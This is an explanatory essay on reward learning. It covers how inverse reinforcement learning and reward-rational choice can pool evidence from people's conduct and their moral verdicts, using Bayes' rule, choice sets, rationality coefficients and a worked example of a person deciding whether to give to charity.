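# Inferring Human Values Jointly from Conduct and Moral Verdicts

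## Conduct and verdicts as evidence of what people value

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning for estimating what a person wants from what they do and say. Early methods used one kind of evidence, usually recordings of someone performing a task well. Newer methods combine several kinds, such as demonstrations, physical corrections, answers to questions, and instructions in ordinary language.

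Moral values are a hard case for such methods because people give two kinds of evidence about them, and the two can conflict. People act, sometimes against their own interests, and they also judge acts, both their own and other people's. For example, someone may believe that giving to charity is right and say so whenever the subject comes up, but give little.

### Reward functions

A reward function, also called the objective, is a rule that scores each course of events by how good it is according to a person's values. For a few tasks, anyone can write the rule down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, gives the example of chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Given that rule, a program can play against itself repeatedly, shift its play towards whatever brings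 more reward, and become better than the best human players. This learning by trial and error is called reinforcement learning.

Most tasks have no such ready-made rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to define "well scrambled" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough approximation often scores highly on it without doing what people wanted. Driving is also hard to specify, because a good driver balances the distance to other cars, the speed limit and the wish to arrive, and hardly anyone could state how much weight each should get. Yet plenty of people can drive, which is why Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as an example of a task that is easier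 to show than to specify.

### Learning from demonstrations

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward under a given reward function. The inverse problem is to find a reward function under which the observed behaviour would have been the best choice. In a typical version, the researcher records an expert's successive situations and actions. A program then takes a candidate reward function, computes how someone pursuing it would behave, and adjusts the candidate until the computed behaviour matches the recording as closely as possible.

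A reward function applies even to situations that the expert never met. Copying the expert directly would be simpler, but the copy would be only as good as the range of situations in the recording. Economists infer preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom changed the rate, so Danish history alone is little guide to what a tax cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe economists who estimated what Danish car owners value, then used the estimate to compute how those owners would respond to tax rates that the country had not tried. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, whose engineers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

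A well-known weakness of the method is that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats this problem as inherent in the task. In the crudest case, a reward function that gives zero to everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any recording. More realistically, a commuter who takes the coast road every morning may like the sea, or she may dislike the traffic lights on the other road. Both explanations predict the same commute as long as the roads stay as they are, but different ones if the council removes the lights. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. They describe this as a heuristic, and it selects one answer without showing that the others are false.

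### Learning from comparisons

People cannot demonstrate some behaviour, such as how a robot with a dozen joints and no human shape should move, but they can often tell good movement from bad when they see it. Christiano and colleagues based their method on this ability. Their program controlled simulated robots and played Atari video games. It periodically showed a person two clips of its own behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person marked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The program fitted a reward function to the answers so far, trained itself to earn more of that reward, and produced new clips for the next round.

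In the fitting step, the difference in estimated reward between two clips gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The method needed little human effort. Contractors answered the average question in three to five seconds, and Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of answers to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, even though they did not know how to write a reward function for backflips by hand.

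Whether comparisons carry more information than demonstrations depends on how many of them there are. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons narrow the range of possible reward functions strictly further, because a comparison can rank any two courses of events, whereas a demonstration rules out only alternatives with the same starting point. The proof treats each answer as a fixed constraint, so it doesn't allow for mistaken answers. A single demonstration, however, can be more informative than a single comparison. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) found this in a small example about a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. The demonstration left fewer possible reward functions than the comparison did because the demonstrator had implicitly rejected every other path across the room.

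### Why researchers pool the evidence

Jeon and colleagues made the broader point that people constantly reveal information about what they want, mostly without meaning to. Someone who shoves a robot aside reveals something about where robots should go in general, and someone who lunges for the off switch reveals that whatever the robot was about to do was very bad. Even a row of shoes by a front door is evidence, because someone must have lined them up. A system that learns only from formal demonstrations ignores all of this information.

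Each kind of evidence also has different gaps, which Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) describe in *MAVRL*. Demonstrations are informative along the expert's path but give almost no information elsewhere. Comparisons rank the options shown but don't establish how the person would make trade-offs beyond them. Ratings give an order but no strength of preference, and an emergency stop marks behaviour as unacceptable without showing what would have been better. The hope is that one source covers another's gaps.

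Their experiments partly support this. In a simulated grid with a trap, they scored learned behaviour from 0 (random) to 100 (as good as behaviour trained on the true reward). Behaviour learned from demonstrations alone scored 46.5, from comparisons alone 78.3, and from all four kinds of feedback together 95.3. Some of that gain came from the pooled runs using more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed, a single informative source often beat the mixture on the grids, although mixtures matched or beat the best single source on the harder control tasks. A computer generated all the feedback from a known reward function, so the sources could be noisy but could not reflect different values.

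*QuickLAP* (2025) describes a system that combines physical corrections with instructions in ordinary language. It reports a study with human users as well as simulations, and some of the users' inputs were contradictory.

### Bayes' rule

Pooling evidence from conduct and verdicts requires a common measure, and most researchers in this line of work use probability. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied this approach to demonstrations. It used Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each candidate reward function, instead of picking a single one as earlier methods did.

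In words, the rule runs as follows. Begin with a probability for each hypothesis before looking at the evidence (the prior). Multiply each prior by the probability of seeing this evidence if that hypothesis were true. Then rescale the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled numbers are the posterior, the probabilities after taking the evidence into account. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

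P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(E | H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, is called the "likelihood". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* entry calls this an unfortunate choice of word. The likelihood is easy to mistake for the probability of the hypothesis.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 drivers in the commuter's town care more about scenery than speed, and the other 70 care more about speed. Suppose also that scenery-lovers take the coast road on 80 per cent of mornings and speed-lovers on 20 per cent. Out of every 100 drivers, 24 scenery-lovers (80 per cent of 30) and 14 speed-lovers (20 per cent of 70) would then take the coast road on an average morning. If the commuter takes it one morning, the probability that she is a scenery-lover therefore rises from 30 per cent to 24 out of 38, or about 63 per cent. If she takes it again the next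 day, the probability rises to about 87 per cent, provided that the second trip is a fresh choice rather than a habit carried over from the day before.

That calculation depended mostly on two numbers, the 80 per cent and the 20 per cent, which observing this one driver could never reveal. They are assumptions about how people turn what they value into what they do. Anyone who wants to learn from both acts and statements needs such an assumption for each. Jeon and colleagues propose reward-rational choice, which treats every act or statement as an approximately reward-maximising choice from a set of options.

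### Conduct, verdict and endorsement

Conduct is what a person does when the act has real consequences, such as setting up a monthly payment to a charity. It includes demonstrations given to a machine, because the machine will base its later behavior on them. A verdict is a judgment that a person expresses about an act, an outcome or a principle, such as telling a friend that one ought to set up a monthly payment to a charity.

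An endorsement is a verdict in which a person stands behind an act or a standard as right, ideally after reflection. Many verdicts fall well short of that. For example, a contractor who spends four seconds choosing between two clips of a wobbling robot has hardly committed herself to anything. In the reward-learning literature, the closest idea to endorsement appears in the chapter on temptation in Milli's doctoral thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022). Milli writes that people who face temptation may act in ways that conflict with "what they would want upon reflection", and she aims to learn the preferences they had before the temptation.

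How well a verdict serves as evidence of a person's values depends partly on what the verdict is about. Someone judging her own past act ("I should have given yesterday") knows the circumstances best but also has the most reason to excuse herself. Someone judging another person's act is less tempted to make excuses but may know little about what the other person gave up. A verdict on a general principle, such as "people with money to spare should give some of it away", covers many cases without mentioning any of them, so someone has to work out which courses of events would satisfy it, which is harder than it sounds. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving again. A human listener would reject that reading at once, because a speaker who wanted the robot to stay still would have asked for that.

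Christiano and colleagues collected verdicts on a machine's behaviour. But according to research that Jeon and colleagues cite, people who reward or punish a robot judge it against what they expected of it, so a punishment may mean "worse than I hoped", while a program that takes it literally would treat it as "bad". People also may not want machines to behave as they think people should.

Reward-learning research has dealt mostly with this last kind of verdict. Jeon and colleagues' catalogue of feedback types includes comparisons of robot behaviour, rewards and punishments for robots, and instructions such as "Avoid the rug", which come closest to a principle. It does not include a person's moral judgments of her own past acts or her neighbour's. The method could naturally be extended to those judgments, but the experiments on robots and video games do not test that extension.

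### One objective behind them all

The case for pooling conduct and verdicts assumes that a single reward function lies behind everything a person does and says, and that each act or statement is imperfect evidence of it. Jeon and colleagues write of "the intended reward", in the singular, and Baur and colleagues write of a "shared latent reward function", where "latent" means that nobody observes it directly. If the assumption holds, a gap between someone's conduct and her verdicts comes from error in one or the other, such as a weak moment in front of the collection box or a polite answer to an interviewer, and not from her having two sets of values. The assumption seems safe enough for a robot and a rug, since a shove and a shouted instruction plausibly express the same wish, but it is open to dispute for moral life.

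### Mira and the charity

Mira, an invented person, has ten chances to give £20 to a charity. She gives three times and keeps the money seven times. Someone also asks her ten times whether giving the £20 or keeping it is better. She answers "giving" nine times and "keeping" once.

Under H1, giving is better than keeping by one unit according to Mira's own values, and under H2, keeping is better by one unit. The unit is a step on the scale of her reward function, not an amount of money, and it is the same size under both hypotheses so that they differ only in direction. Neither hypothesis is a claim about whether giving to charity really is better.

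The question is whether Mira values giving or keeping more, and each hypothesis attributes part of the record to error. If H1 is true, she acted against her values on seven of ten occasions and misreported them once. If H2 is true, she misreported her values on nine of ten occasions, and three times gave away £20 that, by her own values, she should have kept. Both are possible, because people do give in to temptation and do say what sounds good.

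## Describing acts and statements as choices

Applying Bayes' rule to Mira's record requires the probability of each of her acts and answers under H1 and under H2. Jeon and colleagues' model, reward-rational choice, gives these probabilities by the same method for every kind of evidence. For each piece of evidence, the model's user has to describe the options the person had and the events that each option stands for.

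### Choice sets and grounding functions

The choice set is the options from which the person supposedly picked. Sometimes she sees all of them, as when a researcher shows her two clips and asks which is better. More often the set is implicit, such as all the paths a demonstrator could have taken across a room. Implicit sets are useful because the person does the searching and can find a good route among thousands that no researcher could have displayed. Jeon and colleagues point out that they are also risky, because nobody observes an implicit set and a researcher may get it wrong.

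The second ingredient, the grounding function, is needed because a reward function scores courses of events, and many options are not courses of events. For example, the sentence "Do not go over the water", which Jeon and colleagues discuss, has no reward until someone specifies which behaviour it stands for. The grounding function specifies this by mapping each option to one course of events, or to several, each with a probability. When the options are two clips, each clip maps to itself.

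When Mira decides what to do with her £20, her options are giving and keeping, and each maps to itself. When someone asks her which is better, her options are the answers "giving" and "keeping", and the simplest grounding maps each answer to the act it names. Under that grounding, saying "giving" and actually giving are evidence of the same form.

### The formula

The probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from the choice set C is

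P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here ψ is the grounding function, exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If an option stands for several possible courses of events, their average reward replaces r(ψ(c)). The rationality coefficient β determines how reliably the person picks the better option.

Each option has a score, and raising e to the power of β times that score gives the option's weight. An option's probability is its share of the total weight. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

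Under H1, giving scores 1 and keeping scores 0. With β at 1, the weights are 2.718 and 1, and Mira gives 73 per cent of the time. With β at 0 she gives half the time, whatever she values, and with β at 3, 95 per cent of the time. As β grows without limit, her choices become hard constraints on the reward function, because the option she picked must score at least as high as every other. The examples below set β to 1 for convenience, since estimating it is a separate problem. Under H2 the two scores are swapped, so a single gift is 2.7 times as probable under H1 as under H2, and the reverse holds for a single refusal.

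### A person who settles for good enough

Psychologists and economists used this formula, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, long before anyone applied it to robots. Jeon and colleagues add their own justification. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough rather than search for the best one. If all anyone knows about a person is how far her choices fall short of the best available, on average, many patterns of choice would fit. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose, from the patterns that fit what is known, the one that is most spread out and so assumes the least.

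For example, suppose that a donor has three options worth 2, 1 and 0 units to her, and that her choices average 1.5. She might split her choices evenly between the best and middle options, or pick the best three times in four and the worst once in four. But the first pattern implies that she never picks the worst option, and the second that she never picks the middle one, and there is no evidence for either. The maximum-entropy pattern is 61.6 per cent for the best option, 26.8 for the middle and 11.6 for the worst. Each option is 2.3 times as probable as the one a unit below it, which is what the formula gives when β is about 0.83.

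The same result holds for any number of options. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β. A person who never falls short has an infinite β, a person who does no better than chance has a β of zero, and a person who does worse than chance has a negative β.

Simon's person accepts only options above a threshold, whereas the person in the derivation meets the threshold on average and occasionally makes a terrible choice. A larger reservation is that maximum entropy is a rule for not claiming more than we know, not evidence about how people behave. If we know more, for instance that nearly all of a person's lapses favor keeping money, the derivation no longer supports the formula. Milli treats temptation as a violation of the reward-rational assumption because tempted people, perhaps including Mira, systematically deviate from their preferences.

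### Evidence that people give to robots

Jeon and colleagues worked out a choice set and a grounding for each kind of evidence in earlier research. The table lists the main kinds.

| Evidence | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | Itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent to follow the push |
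| Switching off | Switching off; doing nothing | Stopping on the spot; carrying on as planned |
| Approval or disapproval | Reward; punishment | What the robot did; what the person expected it to do |
| Instruction | Every instruction that would make sense in the setting | All behaviour consistent with the instruction, each equally likely |
| Stated objective | Every objective the designer might have written | The robot's behaviour under that objective in the situations the designer had in mind |
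| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The past human behaviour that would have led to that state |

The set of all possible paths for a demonstration is enormous. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that it may be infinite, in which case nobody can compute the sum in the formula directly. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses a common workaround, which is to break the demonstration into steps. At each step the person chooses from the few actions available, and each action's score is the total reward expected to follow from it.

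To correct the robot, the person pushes its arm at one moment, and the grounding spreads that push smoothly along the rest of the path while holding both ends in place. Every possible correction therefore ends where the original path did, so a correction carries no information about whether the robot is heading for the right destination.

A person's decision to switch a robot off is informative only because she could have done nothing. Pressing the switch means that she preferred the robot to stop rather than finish what it had started. By the same formula, leaving the switch alone is evidence for reward functions that rank the robot's plan above stopping.

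The grounding for punishment maps it to behaviour that didn't happen. This makes sense if people judge a robot against their expectations, because punishing it then means preferring the expected behaviour to the actual behaviour. Someone who expected very little may therefore reward a mediocre performance.

Much of what a statement conveys depends on what the speaker could have said instead. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *How to talk so AI will learn* with a person who says she ate some of the cookies. This is literally true even if she ate all of them. But a speaker who had eaten all of them would probably have said "all", which is more precise, so the listener concludes that some are left. The inference works only if "all" was in the speaker's choice set. Jeon and colleagues show that their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model,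 a standard account of this kind of reasoning.

### Stated objectives as evidence

Stated objectives resemble moral principles. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her objective gives no useful guidance about it. A robot that treats the objective as a complete definition of what she wants will drive straight through lava if that is the shortest route.

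They instead treat the objective as evidence of the designer's true values. They assume that she is more likely to write an objective the better the behaviour it would produce, by those values, in the situations she had in mind. Those situations contained no lava, so an objective that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignored it. Her writing one is therefore no reason to think that she would have rejected the other, and the robot should remain uncertain about lava, however definite the written objective looks.

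Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this inference with a planner that prepares for the worst reward function that is still plausible. In simple simulated landscapes, the robot reliably avoided lava that its designer had forgotten. The method also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, although results were much weaker when it first had to sort each patch of ground into one of the familiar types. However, the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even good things such as the authors' example of a giant pot of gold. The model also assumes that designers make independent errors, with no consistent bias.

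One of their approximations treats a stated objective as a set of demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave under that objective in the original setting, pretends that the designer demonstrated this behaviour β times, and learns from those demonstrations in the usual way. A larger β represents more trust in the designer. The robot can then learn from statements and conduct by the same method, at least where the statement is specific enough to derive behaviour from.

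### Moral verdicts

For moral verdicts, one has to build the choice sets and groundings by analogy. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a study of how people teach in their own words, is a useful starting point. In each of 104 pairs, one player steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes without knowing what they were worth. The other player knew the shapes' values and sent chat messages after each round.

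The messages fell into three groups according to what they referred to. Praise or criticism, such as "Good job", refers to what the learner has just done. A remark such as "You should have gone to the living room" refers to something the learner did not do. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" refers to a feature, being in the kitchen, wherever it occurs. Praise and criticism appeared in 63 per cent of rounds, remarks about features in 34 per cent and remarks about what the learner should have done in 6 per cent. The researchers fitted the positive or negative tone of each message to the features in question and did not model the messages as choices. Their division also applies well to moral talk, where blame refers to an act, regret to an alternative the person didn't take, and a principle to a feature.

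#### "A was worse than B"

This verdict comes closest to the ordinary comparison. The options are the two acts, and each stands for the course of events in which it happened. The analyst has to assume that the speaker knows what happened in both cases and is judging the same events the analyst is scoring. If the speaker thinks A was done out of spite and the analyst's description of A leaves out motives, her verdict will look like an error.

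The modeller must also decide what else Mira could have said. Suppose she could have stayed silent when someone asked her about the £20. Silence needs a grounding too. If it expresses indifference, its score lies halfway between those of giving and keeping, and an answer of "giving" remains 2.7 times as probable under H1 as under H2. But people also stay silent when their honest answer would sound bad. If silence stands for keeping, then under H2 Mira had two ways to express her preference for keeping and used neither, so her answer of "giving" becomes 3.7 times as probable under H1 as under H2. Silence would then be twice as probable under H2 as under H1.

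Politeness has the opposite effect. Suppose pleasing the person asking is worth one unit to Mira, and only "giving" pleases them. If H2 is true, the wish to please exactly cancels her preference for keeping, and she says "giving" half the time. If H1 is true, she says it 88 per cent of the time. Each answer of "giving" is now only 1.8 times as probable under H1 as under H2, while the one occasion when she said "keeping" becomes 4.2 times as probable under H2 as under H1. Neither of the language models described above allows for a speaker who wants to be liked. Jeon and colleagues score a sentence by the behaviour it describes, and Sumers and colleagues score it by how well the listener does after hearing it.

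#### Blame

The natural way to model blame is to treat it like punishing a robot. The speaker can either withhold blame, which stands for what the person did, or blame the person, which stands for what the speaker expected instead. Mira may blame her neighbour for giving £5 if she expected £20, and praise him for it if she expected nothing.

However, "expected" can mean either what people predict or what they think they are entitled to demand. The research on robots uses roughly the first meaning, but moral blame seems to depend on the second, since people may confidently predict that a known thief will steal and still blame him when he does. What people think they are entitled to demand is as hard to observe as the values that the analyst wants to infer. Blame also depends on what the blamed person could have done, since few people would blame a neighbour with an empty wallet for giving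 nothing. To interpret Mira's blame, one must therefore know what choice set she attributes to the person she blames.

People sometimes blame a person's character rather than the act. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people work out each other's values, calls judgment of character a distinct mode of moral judgment, in which one starts from a person's apparent dispositions and projects them onto the situations one expects to meet. Someone who says "That was a selfish thing to do" may therefore be judging a long series of expected future acts, and treating the £5 only as a sign of them.

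#### Regret over one's own act

If Mira kept her money and later says "I should have given yesterday", her regret can be described as a choice between keeping the money and giving it, in which she picks giving. The same occasion has then produced two conflicting pieces of evidence, her act and her later statement.

The main assumption concerns what Mira knew when she acted. People often regret an act because of something they learned later. If she had given to a charity that turned out to be fraudulent, she might well regret the gift, but this would not show that she values keeping money over giving it. The grounding must therefore specify whether she is comparing the two acts as they looked at the time or as they turned out. It must also specify which alternative she has in mind, because "I shouldn't have done that" doesn't identify one. She might have preferred to give more, give less or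 give to someone else.

#### "Lying is wrong"

One could treat a principle as an instruction, so that "lying is wrong" stands for every course of events without a lie. Someone who never speaks again also satisfies this instruction, so one has to rule out that reading by comparing the principle with other things the speaker might have said. One could instead treat the principle as a remark about a feature, here lying, and give that feature a negative weight wherever it occurs. This is simpler, but it commits the speaker to verdicts on cases she may never have considered, such as lying to keep a birthday party secret.

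Inverse reward design more carefully treats the principle as reliable evidence about the situations the speaker had in mind, perhaps fraud, broken promises and cheating on a partner, and as weak evidence elsewhere. If forbidding all lies and forbidding only harmful ones would lead to the same behaviour in those situations, her statement doesn't show which she meant. This approach requires an additional assumption about which situations she had in mind, and she may not be able to report them.

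A wrong assumption of this kind can do harm. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) simulated a speaker who advises a listener on picking mushrooms. Speakers who cared only about the current patch often gave direct instructions or exaggerated, while those who cared about many future patches described the mushrooms truthfully. Listeners who mistook advice about one patch for general advice overgeneralised, and did worse than listeners who took the words literally. Similarly, a parent who stands beside a broken vase and tells a child that lying is always wrong may be exaggerating to deal with the immediate situation.

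Sumers and colleagues reduced the danger by having the listener infer both what the speaker valued and how far ahead she was looking. Milli reports that even when people act in order to teach, a robot makes more robust inferences if it assumes they are simply pursuing reward than if it assumes they are teaching. Both results suggest caution about reading hidden lessons into what people say.

### When the choice set is wrong

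*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a robot is mistaken about the options a person had. In one example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts. One is cheap and plain, and the other is expensive and flashy, with fewer peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

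They then ran simulations in which a person demonstrated a route across a grid with lava in it, and a robot learned from the demonstration while assuming the wrong set of alternatives. They measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. Usually it lost nothing, because its conclusions did not shift enough to change its behaviour. The average loss depended on whether the best option had been available to the person. If it had, a robot that assumed too few options lost 0.04 on average, and one that assumed too many gained 0.04. These figures are equal and opposite because swapping the true and assumed sets turns one mistake into the other.

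Losses were larger when the best option existed only in the robot's assumptions. They averaged 0.23 when the options the robot assumed included everything the person could really have done. When the robot also left out some of the person's real options, losses averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7 in one case. For example, a person has only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the worse route but assumes she had several others that were shorter and had less lava. Because she seems to have rejected these, the robot concludes that she likes long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth.

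The same mistake is easy to make about Mira. So far she has made three gifts and seven refusals, which favours H2. But suppose she had no money on four of the seven occasions when she did not give. Her choice set on those occasions contained only keeping. With a single option, the numerator and denominator of the formula are equal, so the probability of keeping is 1 under both hypotheses, and those four occasions favour neither. That leaves three gifts and three refusals, which together favour neither hypothesis. An analyst who left giving in the choice set would have treated each of the four occasions as 2.7 times as probable under H2 as under H1.

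Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options, because this was comparatively harmless in their simulations. That advice would mislead an analyst here, because the larger set wrongly includes giving. They say a robot that includes all the real options cannot be completely misled, but this holds only if the person had at least two options, and Mira had one. If H1 is true, keeping was the worst option in the analyst's set, so each of the four occasions pushes the conclusion directly away from the truth.

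The record of gifts and refusals would not reveal the error. A robot can tell that its choice set is wrong when a person does something it had thought impossible, but keeping is possible under either description. Detecting the error would require other information, such as Mira's bank balance. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise lists complete information about the menu of choices as a limiting assumption of learning from observed choices.

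A bank balance also may not settle whether giving was an option. If Mira knew the collection was coming and spent her money on the way there, she could have given, and the relevant choice was her earlier decision to spend. She may also have walked past the collection box without seeing it, like the shopper with the peanuts.

Someone with no money to give can still say that giving is better. Mistakes about what people could have done therefore tend to distort the evidence from conduct more than the evidence from verdicts. The choice sets for verdicts can be wrong in other ways, for instance when a questionnaire offers only two answers to someone whose real answer is "it depends".

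### Duties and prohibitions

Some verdicts do not fit the formula well, however carefully one describes the options. The formula needs a score for every option, but "you must keep your promises" and "never torture anyone" mark acts as required or forbidden without ranking outcomes.

Defenders of the formula can reply that the scores need not depend only on outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls reward functions "consequentialist" if they depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. Such a function gives the same score to a fortune whether someone earned it or stole it. Jeon and colleagues instead define reward over the whole course of events, including people's actions. A lie can therefore lower the score even if it doesn't change the outcome.

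It is harder to say how large the penalty should be. If it is finite, a large enough benefit outweighs it, which someone who holds that lying is absolutely forbidden would deny. If it is infinite, the formula gives any lie a probability of zero. A single lie would then prove that the person never held the prohibition, although most people who hold one have broken it at some point. And if every available option involves a lie, all the weights are zero and the formula can't assign probabilities.

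Another difficulty is that some people would refuse to tell one lie even to prevent five other people from lying. A reward function with a fixed penalty for each lie would assign a higher reward to telling it. The defender can restrict the penalty to the person's own lies, since a full description of events includes who said what. This works, but each such change widens the range of reward functions under consideration, and if the range could fit every possible set of verdicts, no set of verdicts could be used to test it.

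A single reward function can account for verdicts about acts that go beyond duty. Suppose someone thinks it would be good of Mira to give away her £20 but that she has no obligation to. Comparing the two options directly, he picks giving, yet he doesn't blame her for keeping the money. These verdicts are consistent if blame is relative to what he thinks he may demand of her, and he demands nothing.

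A different defence is that rules are shortcuts. *Inferring Hidden Motives* notes that nobody can calculate the full expected value of every decision, so people rely on rules about which actions are forbidden. If so, "lying is wrong" is a rough summary of a more complicated reward function, and an analyst can treat it like the engineer's incomplete objective. This is plausible for a rule such as "never drive after drinking", which people readily explain by the harm it prevents. It is less convincing for someone who thinks torture would be wrong even if it did more good than harm, because she would not accept that her rule summarises anything else.

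## Estimating how noisy each kind of evidence is

So far β has been 1 for everything Mira did and said, which assumes that her acts and her answers are equally reliable. That is unlikely to be true of anyone. In robotics, the difference can arise simply because steering a robot arm is harder than choosing the better of two videos, so the same person, with the same values, makes more errors in her demonstrations than in her comparisons.

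β determines how much each piece of evidence counts. One gift from Mira multiplies the odds of H1 against H2 by e to the power β, so the earlier factor of 2.7 falls to 1.1 if β is 0.1 and rises to 20 if β is 3. An analyst who uses a single β for both sources has therefore assumed that a gift and an answer of "giving" are equally strong evidence.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or gave every kind of feedback the same value by rule of thumb. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, a more recent paper, still uses one β in its formulas for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching off.

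### Calibration on a known reward

To measure β, Ghosal and colleagues told a person which reward function to pursue and then collected her demonstrations or comparisons. Since they already knew the reward function, β was the only unknown in the formula, and they chose the value that made her recorded choices most probable.

Suppose a person chooses between two options, one of them better by one unit, and picks the better one nine times in ten. The best-fitting β is the value at which the formula gives that choice a probability of 90 per cent, which is the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.2. If she picks the better option seven times in ten, β is 0.85.

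They first tried this on simulated people in a grid of coloured squares, where a reward function gives each colour a value. They fitted β using five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then used it to infer an unknown reward function from five more. When the simulated person made many mistakes, the fitted β gave much better results than a default of 1, and did about as well as the true β.

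### Guessing too high and guessing too low

In these simulations, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why.

The first is that if a person never makes mistakes, her true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. This holds for Mira's two hypotheses, but the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. With the denominator included, the claim can fail, because a reward function that puts a wide gap between the chosen option and the rest fits better than one with a narrow gap, even if the narrow one is true.

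The second is that a robot becomes more confident as its assumed β rises, because each choice then shifts the odds further.

The third concerns mistakes. When a person picks a worse option, the probability of that choice under her true reward function has an upper limit that shrinks exponentially as β rises. If H1 is true, the formula gives Mira a 27 per cent chance of keeping her £20 on any one occasion when β is 1, 5 per cent when β is 3, and less than 1 per cent when β is 5. A robot that overrates her reliability will treat a single lapse as nearly conclusive evidence against the values she really has.

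Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise using a low estimate of a person's reliability when no accurate estimate is available. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this for small datasets, since its method learned best from a few demonstrations when it underestimated the expert's reliability.

How safe the advice is depends on what the estimate is for. Ghosal and colleagues mainly measured how much reward a robot loses by acting on what it has inferred, and a low β reduced that reward only slightly. But underestimating β did make the inferred reward values less accurate. That hardly matters if the goal is for a robot to take a good route, but it matters more if the goal is to learn how much Mira cares about giving.

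### Biases that lean one way

β describes random error, and people also err systematically. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases in demonstrations. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards. People with an "extremal" bias attended to the most intense moments of an experience and neglected the rest. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimated it.

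Fitting β helped with the first two biases because it kept the robot from trusting the demonstrations too much, even though no value of β describes either bias correctly. When the simulated person was both myopic and extremal, a robot that assumed β was 1 had a loss of 0.37, where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward function and 1 is no better than acting at random. The loss fell to 0.11 with a fitted β, and to 0.05 when the robot knew the exact biases.

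Fitting β brought no improvement under optimism. The best β varied a lot between reward functions, so a value measured on the calibration task did not carry over to the real one. Strong optimism also produced behaviour that the formula could not reproduce well with any reward function. Under some severe biases, including myopia, every candidate reward function fitted about equally well, and adjusting β cannot fix this.

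If temptation leads Mira to keep her money, her errors all lean towards keeping it. It is unclear whether a fitted β would help with such a bias, because in these simulations it softened some one-sided errors and left others unchanged.

### Seven people and a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people aged 21 to 58. The participants saw a table showing the points for each colour and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. To make demonstrating hard, the researchers had the marker move six steps a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the participant pressed a key. Comparisons had no time limit, and participants could see how long each route spent on each colour.

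To test each reward function, the researchers fitted β on the other four. The fitted β did better than a default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02), but made no significant difference for comparisons, where people made few mistakes (p = 0.34). The gain was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, and the researchers designed the interface to produce the difference in noise, so the study is stronger evidence for the method than for how reliable demonstrations usually are.

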